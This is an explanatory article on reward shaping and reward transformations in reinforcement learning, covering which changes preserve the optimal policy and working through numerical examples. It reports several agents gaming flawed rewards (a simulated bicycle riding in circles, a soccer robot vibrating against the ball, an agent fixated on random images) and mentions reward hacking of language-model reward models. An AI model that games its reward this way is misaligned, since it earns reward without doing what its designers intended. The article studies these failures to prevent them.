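# Reward transformation and reward shaping in reinforcement learning: when changing the reward changes the best policy

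## What are a reward, a policy and an objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, control robots and, more recently, finish training large language models.

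Designers often change the reward before the program learns from it. They add bonuses for progress, cap large values, take logarithms or rescale rewards to a common range. Some of these changes alter which behaviour is best, but it isn't always obvious from the formula which ones do. Identifying them requires a few definitions, most of them from a mathematical model called the Markov decision process.

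### The parts of a decision problem

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the position of a robot in a building or the arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. This change may be random, so the model includes transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. The agent also receives a reward R(s, a, s′), a single number that may be negative. The model assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

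Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, writes the whole problem as five items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a discount factor γ and the reward function. Changing the reward alters only the last item, so the robot and the building stay the same.

A policy is a rule that says which action, or which probabilities of actions, to take in each state. The return, G, is the total reward collected in one run, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1:

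G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a run produces rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons to discount rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total finite when a run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. It also favours earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the assumed probability that the interaction ends at the next step. When the last step is known in advance, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

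The discount factor γ is part of the task, because changing it can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose the agent in the example can also choose a door at the start that gives a reward of 4 immediately and ends the run. At γ = 0.9, waiting for the reward of 10 is better, because it is worth 8.1 at the start. At γ = 0.5, it is worth only 2.5, so the door is better.

Most environments involve chance, so one policy can produce many returns. The standard objective is the expected return, which is the average over all the runs a policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better on the stated objective, so there may be more than one optimal policy.

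The average total reward does not reflect how much the total varies. A policy that earns 10 every time has the same average as one that earns 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, so someone who prefers the sure 10 needs either a different reward or a different objective. This bears on the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal.

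### The Bellman equation

Two more quantities help compare individual actions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. V* and Q* are the highest values any policy can achieve.

The example with the door shows how to compute them, working backwards at γ = 0.9. In the last state the only action pays 10, so its value is 10. One step earlier, the agent gets 0 now and a state worth 10 next, which makes 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the start, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the door is worth 4, so V* there is the larger number, 8.1. The Bellman optimality equation puts the same calculation in general form:

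Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is therefore its average reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q*.

A learning algorithm usually has to manage without the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

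Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size η sets how far each correction goes. This update depends on the task only through r and γ. If the designer adds a bonus of 5 to the door, the return from taking the door rises from 4 to 9, while the return from waiting stays at 8.1. A correct algorithm then learns to take the door, because its updates use the reward of 9 and not the 4 that the designer had in mind.

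Changing the reward can therefore change the task, so it helps to distinguish two decision problems. Klassen calls them M, which has the original reward R, and M′, which has the reward R′ = R + F, where F is the added reward. The agent learns on M′, but people care how well it does on M. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise describes additive shaping as training with R + F and evaluating with R alone.

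### Why designers alter rewards

Researchers change R despite this problem because the original reward is often hard to learn from. The most common complaint is that R is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach the goal. Bahrpeyma's example is a robot arm that registers success only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. An untrained arm moving at random may never complete the sequence. Reward may also arrive late, or as one score for the whole run, without indicating which decision earned it. Reward shaping adds an extra reward F to R to guide learning, such as a small bonus each time the hand gets closer to the object.

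Differences in reward scale can also make learning unstable. In the Q-learning update, larger rewards produce larger corrections. If one video game gives single points and another gives thousands, a step size that works for the first may make the estimates for the second fluctuate widely. Designers who want to use the same settings for both games will rescale or cap the rewards.

A third reason to change the reward is dislike of risk. A designer who prefers the sure 10 to the gamble on 20 can transform the reward so that the second 10 counts for less than the first. The designer is deliberately changing which policy is best.

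Designers may also distrust the reward itself. Developers of language models commonly use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. Bahrpeyma lists these scores among the imperfect proxies for what people want, since a single number has to represent the quality of an entire response. Training hard against a proxy can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways that don't serve its intended purpose. A designer who doubts that very high scores mean very good answers may flatten the top of the scale, so that raising an already high score adds little reward.

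### Kinds of alteration, and where a curve can go

Designers commonly change a reward R in three ways. They can add a term F, which turns R into R + F. The best-known case is potential-based shaping, where F depends only on a score for the state before the action and a score for the state after it. They can also rescale or shift the reward, which turns R into cR + d with c positive. Or they can apply a nonlinear function f, such as a logarithm, a square root or a cap, which turns R into f(R). The steps from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 are equal, and they stay equal under cR + d but generally not under f.

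Many methods either replace R with a learned substitute or leave R unchanged and modify the policy, the gradient or the choice of training tasks. Bahrpeyma reserves the word "shaping" for additions to R, because the standard guarantees apply directly only to them.

The designer also has to choose which of four things a curve acts on. In the table, p is the success rate on one task or prompt, and Q is the estimate that the learner stores.

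| Name | What the curve acts on | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Per-reward transform | Each reward, before the rewards are added up | f(r₀) + γf(r₁) + γ²f(r₂) + … |
| Total transform | The return of a whole run, before averaging over runs | E[f(G)] |
| Value-estimate transform | The learner's predictions of future reward; each update undoes the curve and then reapplies it | f( r + γ f⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′)) ) |
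| Success-rate transform | The probability of success, after averaging over attempts | f(p) |

The effect of a transformation depends on where it is applied. For example, if an undiscounted run has rewards of 9 and 16, taking the square root of each reward gives a total of 3 + 4 = 7, while taking the square root of the total, 25, gives 5. Or suppose one attempt in four succeeds at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Taking the root of each reward changes nothing, so the average stays at 0.25, but the root of the success rate is 0.5. A description of a system that "uses a square-root reward" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the root is applied.

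### The best policy and the speed of learning

Changing the reward can affect both which policies are optimal and how fast an agent learns, and people often confuse these two effects. Researchers call it policy invariance when a change leaves the optimal policies the same. The optimal policies depend only on the decision problem, while learning speed also depends on the algorithm, how it explores and its initial estimates.

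A change to the reward can speed up or slow down learning, whether or not it changes the best policy. The door example shows most of these combinations. A bonus of 8 for the first step of waiting makes the first reward 8 for waiting and 4 for the door. The best policy is unchanged, and the agent can find it sooner. If the door gets a bonus of 3 instead, waiting is still best, by 8.1 to 7, but learning may slow down, because an agent that has just collected 7 at the door and has seen only zeros from waiting has less reason to keep trying to wait. A bonus of 5 makes the door better than waiting, by 9 to 8.1, so the agent may quickly settle on the door, which is the wrong policy under the original reward.

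*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell presented in Klassen's slides, treats the optimal policy and learning speed separately. It proves which reward changes preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and it reports experiments in which well-chosen shaping cut learning time substantially. Because the proof does not explain this speedup, Laud and DeJong (2003) investigated what makes one reward quicker to learn from than another in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*.

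Laud and DeJong's answer is based on the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. In the original door problem the horizon is three, because the agent can't tell that waiting was right until it gets the third reward. The bonus of 8 cuts the horizon to one. This matters because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. In an environment without chance, an agent with four actions has 4³ = 64 plans at a horizon of three, and more than a million at a horizon of ten. Laud and DeJong built an algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. They designed it to make the analysis tractable, so the bound does not carry over to commonly used algorithms. In a brief experiment, however, they found that ordinary Q-learning also benefits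 from a shorter horizon.

A guarantee of policy invariance doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the guarantee for potential-based shaping "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". A badly chosen potential can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning without limit, without changing the best policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential can make an agent learn from fewer samples. If every Q-value starts at zero and the first rewards are negative, the actions the agent has tried look worse than the untried ones, so it tries those next. If the first rewards are positive, it tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Adding a constant can switch the agent from one of these behaviors to the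 other.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) acknowledges that arbitrary changes to a reward may improve performance but don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. A learning curve that climbs faster after a change is evidence of faster learning, but it doesn't show that the optimal policy is unchanged. If the curve plots the altered reward, it may not even be evidence of progress on the original task. In the door example, the agent with the bonus of 5 has a return of 9 under the altered reward but only 4 under the original.

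## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

The simplest changes multiply every reward by the same number or add the same number to every reward. When the objective is the expected return, multiplying by a positive number c never changes the best policy, because every expected return becomes c times as large and the order of the policies stays the same. In the door problem, where waiting is worth 8.1 and the door is worth 4, multiplying the rewards by 10 changes these values to 81 and 40. A negative c would reverse the order, and c = 0 would make every policy tie.

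Adding a constant d to every reward doesn't change the best policy if the task never ends and γ is below 1. The value of every policy then rises by d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to the value of every policy. The constant also doesn't change the best policy if every run lasts the same number of steps.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the agent can influence how long a run lasts. A positive constant favors longer runs, and a negative one favors shorter runs. Take an undiscounted task in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, every other reward is zero, and a run ends at the goal or after 20 steps. Suppose the goal is 3 steps away. Going straight there earns 10, and loitering for all 20 steps earns nothing. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, going straight there earns 10 + 3 = 13, but loitering for all 20 steps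 earns 20. The best policy is now to loiter for 17 steps and use the last 3 to reach the goal, which earns 10 + 20 = 30.

Adding a negative constant has the opposite effect and favors shorter runs. Suppose the goal is 12 steps away and gives a reward of 10, but the agent can also crash on its first step, which ends the run with a reward of 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, reaching the goal earns 10 − 12 = −2 and crashing at once earns −1, so crashing is best. Crashing is best whenever the penalty per step exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91.

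A penalty per step can belong in the original reward, for instance when the goal is to arrive quickly, but adding one to a task that didn't have it can change the best policy. Subtracting the average reward from every reward shifts rewards by a constant in the same way, though it looks like routine data cleaning.

### Adding differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell identified a much larger family of harmless changes. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each reward

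F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states, in which the agent receives a bonus for moving uphill and a penalty for moving downhill. The potential can be any function of the state, even an unhelpful one, but it must be bounded if the task never ends. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus proved a similar result in 1975, calling it the transformation method.

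The theorem is that R and R + F have the same optimal policies. Klassen proves it from the Bellman optimality equation of the original problem:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ( max Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Φ(s′) is the same whichever action a′ comes next, so it can move inside the maximum. Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the equation becomes

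Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the problem with reward R + F. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so it doesn't change which action is best.

The same subtraction works for the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 0.5 short of the optimum under R also falls 0.5 short under R + F. This is useful because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and the policy they find is as close to optimal for the original problem as for the shaped one.

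The theorem also follows from adding up F along a single run. Over three steps, the total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every run from that state by the same constant. This proof holds for each run separately, while the Bellman proof covers only averages over runs.

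We can check the cancellation numerically in the door problem. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at the start, 5 after one step of waiting, 8 after two, and 0 when the run ends.

| Step | Original reward | Added F | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of waiting | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second step of waiting | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Last step of waiting | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |
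| Door | 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 |

Waiting still has a return of 4.5 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.81 × 2 = 8.1, and the door still has a return of 4. But waiting now gives a higher reward than the door on the first step.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential is V*. In the door problem, it makes the reward 0 for every step of waiting and 4 − 8.1 = −4.1 for the door, so a single reward is enough to show which choice was right. Anyone who already knew V* would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of it can also serve as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell used one in a grid world where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that as the potential.

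Because the potentials cancel, no policy can raise its total shaping reward by going in circles, as a simulated bicycle once did under a cruder bonus. Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping reward, so Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that a loop earns none. But the discounted shaping total over the whole run is guaranteed to be the same for every policy.

The discount factor in F must also be the one the task uses. Suppose a designer rewards plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), in a task where γ is 0.9. This equals the potential-based term plus 0.1 × Φ(s′), so the agent gets extra reward at every step for being in states with high potential, which can change the best policy.

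### Why other additions carry no general guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward F depends on the state, the action and the next state but doesn't have the potential-based form, then there are some transition probabilities and some original reward R for which optimizing R + F leads to a policy that is suboptimal under R. F may still be harmless in the designer's own environment.

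The earlier bonus of 3 for the door is not potential-based, yet waiting stayed the best choice. If the final reward is 8 instead of 10, waiting is worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48. That is more than the door's original value of 4, but the same bonus raises the door's value to 7 and makes it the better choice. A designer who doesn't know these values in advance can't tell whether the bonus will change the best choice.

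*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains the converse with an idea from physics. It calls an added reward conservative if its discounted total is the same for any two endless runs that begin in the same state, just as the work done against gravity depends on the change in height, not the route. The paper proves that an added reward is conservative exactly when it comes from a bounded potential. Any other F therefore gives different totals to some pair of runs from the same state. If those totals differ by 3, and R favours the run with the smaller total under F by only 2, then adding F reverses their order.

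The original converse assumes the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so that any state might follow any other. Real designers usually know more, for example that an agent in a grid world can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues showed that even with this kind of knowledge, potential-based shaping is often still the only addition that is safe for every R. This holds when the designer knows which moves are impossible but not the probabilities of the others, and when, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

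The converse doesn't cover additions that depend on more than the current transition. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, often depend on the history of the run. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that keeps such bonuses from changing the best policy in tasks that end. It cancels each bonus before the run is over. If γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 2, the designer can subtract 2/0.9³ ≈ 2.74 three steps later, which equals 2 when discounted back to the step where the agent received the bonus.

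### Tasks that end

When a run stops at step N, the sum of the shaping rewards is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the run stops, and the agent's actions affect both.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, each one step away from the agent. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent starts in a state with a potential of 0, so the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10, the final state with no original reward has the higher shaped reward.

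Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes the problem and returns the shaped rewards in the example to 100 and 0. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward F to zero on the last step, but found that this doesn't work. With F set to zero there, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), which still depends on the state before the last one.

A time limit also creates final states. If the designer stops every run after 1,000 steps, the potential has to be zero in whatever state the agent occupies at that moment, even though the same state keeps its usual potential when a run passes through it. A zero potential at the end can produce odd-looking numbers, such as the −8 on the last step of the door problem, which removes most of the agent's reward for finishing. That deduction cancels the bonuses the agent collected on the way.

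The same rule explains why adding a constant reward leaves the best policy unchanged in endless tasks but can change it in tasks that end. With γ below 1, adding a constant d at every step is potential-based shaping with Φ = −d/(1 − γ) in every state. If the final state also has this potential, it violates the condition that the final potential be zero. A run of N steps then gains d(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which grows with N when d is positive. Setting the final potential to zero changes the last added reward from d to d/(1 − γ). This equals the discounted total of receiving d at that step and every later step forever, so the added reward gives the agent no reason to prolong the run.

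### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning, for example by basing it on the latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the designer pairs the versions correctly. In Bahrpeyma's notation, Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, and the addition is

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The terms for entering and leaving a state then use the same version of the potential, so the middle terms cancel as before. If the task never ends, or the final potential is fixed at zero, the total is −Φ₀(s₀) for every policy.

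Suppose instead that a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and the designer then lowers it to 2 and uses the new value when the agent leaves. The agent gains 5 on arrival but loses only 2 on departure, so visiting the state gives it extra reward that has nothing to do with the task.

This mistake is easy to make in software that stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update the stored shaping rewards. If the software recomputes the arrival term with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both terms with the current potential, each round of training uses ordinary potential-based shaping, although the rewards the agent learns to predict change between rounds.

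When the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger decision problem whose state includes those estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the guarantee carries over to the original environment.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Wiewiora showed that, for Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the table's initial entries. One learner starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. Another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the original reward. Both go through the same sequence of states, actions and rewards.

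Let ΔQ be the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that the two learners' changes have matched so far. On the next step, both learners correct their entry by the step size times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[ Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The potentials in this expression come from the reward for learner A and from the stored estimates for learner B. Because the corrections are equal, both tables change by the same amounts throughout training, and B's entries stay higher than A's by Φ(s). That gap is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values works the same way on both tables. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimated value, doing so with occasional random choices, and the common softmax rule.

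In this setting, a designer can use the potential to set the initial Q-values instead of shaping the reward. The equivalence also shows how a bad potential can slow learning, since a potential that is too low has the same effect as initial Q-values that are too low. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the initial Q-values are too low, the number of steps needed to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the growth is only polynomial.

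The result extends to several related algorithms, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for agents that use a neural network, which has no separate value for each state to initialise. The equivalence fails when the agent's rule for choosing actions depends on the absolute size of the values. Wiewiora suggested that shaping may still have an advantage over initialisation in continuous environments, because the designer can choose a potential that the agent's representation couldn't express.

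### What else is harmless in a known environment

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. If they are known and fixed, many more reward changes have this property. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues them, mainly to study programs that infer a reward from someone's behaviour, which can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour.

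Redistributing reward between an action's possible next states leaves the best policy unchanged if the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the reward is 4 for X and 6 for Y. Changing the rewards to 0 and 10 keeps the average at 5, so the action's Q-value doesn't change, and neither does anything that depends only on Q-values, including the best policy. Rewards for transitions that can't happen can take any value.

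The largest class consists of all the changes that keep the set of optimal policies the same. Skalse and colleagues describe it exactly. A new reward R₂ belongs to the class if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Here Ψ is the new optimal value function. In the door problem, the designer could raise the door's reward from 4 to 8, or lower it to −100, and waiting would remain the only optimal choice.

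This class is of limited use for designing a reward in advance, because checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and the agent is being trained to find that out. The condition also guarantees only that the best policy stays best, not that the other policies keep their ranking. Raising the door's reward to 8 keeps waiting optimal but makes the door almost as good under the new reward, so an algorithm that finds only a nearly optimal policy could choose the door.

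A stricter requirement is to preserve every preference between gambles over whole runs, such as a 30% chance of one run and a 70% chance of another. Skalse and colleagues proved that only three kinds of change, and combinations of them, meet this requirement: positive scaling, potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to rewards the agent can never reach. Applying an increasing function to each reward does not generally preserve these preferences, because it keeps the order of single rewards but not necessarily of their sums or averages.

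Harmless changes can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the probability of reaching state X rises from 50% to 90% once a robot leaves the simulator. The original payments of 4 and 6 now average 4.2, but the redistributed payments of 0 and 10 average only 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can give the actions any average reward in the second. Potential-based shaping remains harmless when transition probabilities change.

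### When the objective is not the plain expected return

All of these guarantees assume that the agent maximises expected return alone. Some objectives also penalise the policy itself. For example, developers of language models often subtract a KL penalty with weight α, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting model. Potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged, because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't affect the penalty. Scaling the rewards can change the best policy, because multiplying them by c has the same effect on it as dividing α by c. A c greater than 1 therefore weakens the penalty relative to the rewards.

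Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern for policies that receive a bonus for keeping their actions random, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform starting policy. The harmless changes are redistribution and potential-based shaping, while positive scaling can change the best policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the formula behind this result. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the weight on randomness. With τ = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0 in a one-step task, the better action has a probability of 73%. Doubling the rewards raises that to 88%, while adding 5 to both leaves it at 73%.

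Other objectives depend on the spread of returns. Exponential utility, for example, ranks policies by the certainty equivalent (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], where a negative β means aversion to risk. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every certainty equivalent, so the ranking stays the same. Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking, because it shifts the return of every run from a given starting state by the same constant. Scaling the rewards by c has the same effect on the ranking as replacing β with cβ, which can change the best policy. With β = −0.1, an even chance of 20 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 5.66, so it is better than a sure 5. After the rewards are doubled, the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 6.75, so the sure amount, now 10, is better.

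Replacing a random reward with its mean is also no longer safe when the objective depends on risk. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a warehouse that holds two units. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each unit sells for 8, and customers want zero, one or two units with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Ordering two units for the empty warehouse pays −8, 0 or 8, with a mean of 0. Replacing this random reward with 0 preserves the expected return but hides the 25% chance of losing 8. Ma and Yu instead enlarge the state to record the latest transition and its reward, which preserves the whole sequence of rewards. They measure risk by a quantile, meaning the return that a run exceeds with some chosen probability. Scaling or shifting the returns scales or shifts the quantile by the same amount, so both changes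 are safe under this measure.

When the objective is the average logarithm of the return, scaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged but adding a constant to every return can change it, the opposite of exponential utility. The logarithm is defined only for positive returns, and scaling them by a positive c adds log c to every run's score. For an example of a shift, a sure return of 4 is better than an even chance of 1 or 9, because the gamble is equivalent to a sure √(1 × 9) = 3. If 10 is added to every return, the gamble on 11 or 19 is equivalent to a sure √(11 × 19) ≈ 14.46, which is better than the sure 14.

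Potential-based shaping can therefore change the best policy when the objective uses the logarithm of the return, because shaping shifts every return by −Φ(s₀). The designer can prevent this by choosing a potential that is zero in every starting state, as in the table for the door problem. If the potential is also zero wherever runs end, shaping does not change the return of any run, so it cannot affect an objective that depends only on returns. In the table below, there is a single starting state and the potential is zero at the end of every run. "Shift" means adding the same constant to the return of every run.

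| Objective | Positive scaling by c | Shift | Potential-based shaping | Replacing a random reward by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Expected return with a KL penalty | Unsafe, unless α is also multiplied by c | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Exponential utility | Unsafe, unless β is also divided by c | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Quantile of the return | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
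| Expected logarithm of the return | Safe | Unsafe | Safe only if Φ is zero at the start | Unsafe |

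## How can a well-meant bonus make the wrong policy best?

The classic accidents with reward bonuses have a common cause. A designer gives the agent a bonus for progress towards the goal, but the agent can undo the progress with little loss of reward and then get the bonus again. Repeating this loop can yield more reward than finishing the task.

### Loops that pay

Klassen shows this with a bicycle that can move one position forward or back along a row of four. It starts at the first position, and the goal is just past the fourth. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting. To teach the agent which way to go, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move except the one into the goal. The table compares this bonus with a potential that rises by 3 at each position.

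| Behaviour | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the bonus, each loop forward and back earns 1, so the bicycle can always earn more by adding another loop before it heads for the goal. Even if it never goes to the goal, its total reward passes that of the straight ride after 107 loops, or 214 moves.

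A smaller bonus would have been harmless here. The loop yields the bonus minus 2, so with a bonus of 1.5 the straight ride stays best. But to choose a safe size, the designer has to know, for every point where the agent can earn the bonus, how little reward the agent can lose by going back to earn it again, and nobody knows all of these values in a large environment.

The potential works at any size because it subtracts 3 from the reward when the agent moves back, so the loop's total reward is −2 again, as it was originally. Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9, the same as the fourth position, so the reward for the final step is still 100. This is consistent with the rule that the final potential must be zero, because subtracting 9 from every potential puts the goal at zero without changing any of the shaping rewards.

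Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, states the general condition for undiscounted tasks: the added rewards must sum to zero around every loop.

The bicycle example in the slides comes from an actual experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned the bonus whenever it approached the goal and received no penalty for moving away.

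Parr describes a variant in which the designer rewards the agent for staying upright. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, riding in circles may be the best policy, because the balancing rewards add up to more than the reward for arriving. The bonus is for time spent upright rather than progress, so it causes the same problem as adding a positive constant to every reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. A standard example is a soccer robot that gets a bonus for touching the ball. In Parr's account, the robot "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. Suppose the reward is 1 for a goal and 0.1 for a touch, γ is 0.99, and the robot can touch the ball on every second step. Touching it forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5, five times as much as scoring immediately.

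A potential of 0.1 when the robot is touching the ball, and zero otherwise, removes the incentive. Making contact adds 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 to the reward. Losing contact one step later subtracts 0.1, which is also 0.099 when discounted back one step, so the two cancel.

### Exploration bonuses that don't fade

Designers also reward agents for exploring. They expect most of these bonuses, known as intrinsic motivation, to fade as the environment becomes familiar, but some don't. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for reaching situations it could not predict. The agent became "addicted" to a screen of random images, because no agent can learn to predict such images and so the bonus for watching them never ran out.

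A bonus for rarely visited places also persists if the count of visits restarts with every run. Forbes and colleagues tested such a bonus in DoorKey, one of the small grid-world tasks in the MiniGrid collection. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Apart from the bonus, its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The bonus for the nth visit to a square in a run was w/n, where w is a weight.

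Whether this bonus changes the best policy depends on its weight w and the discount factor γ. With w = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an extra step before the goal reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005 but adds 0.025 if it takes the agent to a new square, so wandering is worthwhile. With w = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the same step adds only 0.005 and reduces the goal reward by up to 0.01, so wandering is rarely worthwhile.

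Forbes and colleagues' remedy is to give the bonuses as usual and subtract them all on the last step. As in Generalized Reward Matching, the deduction is large enough to offset discounting, so the bonuses add nothing to the return.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the condition for this to be safe: the bonus must not depend on the agent's future actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition. Forbes and colleagues name one exception, empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its later actions have a lot of influence.

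A bonus that adds up to zero can still help, because the agent takes a long time to learn this. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the deduction as lengthening the reward horizon, the delay that Laud and DeJong linked to slow learning. Here the delay is useful, because the agent follows the bonuses early in training and learns to ignore them later.

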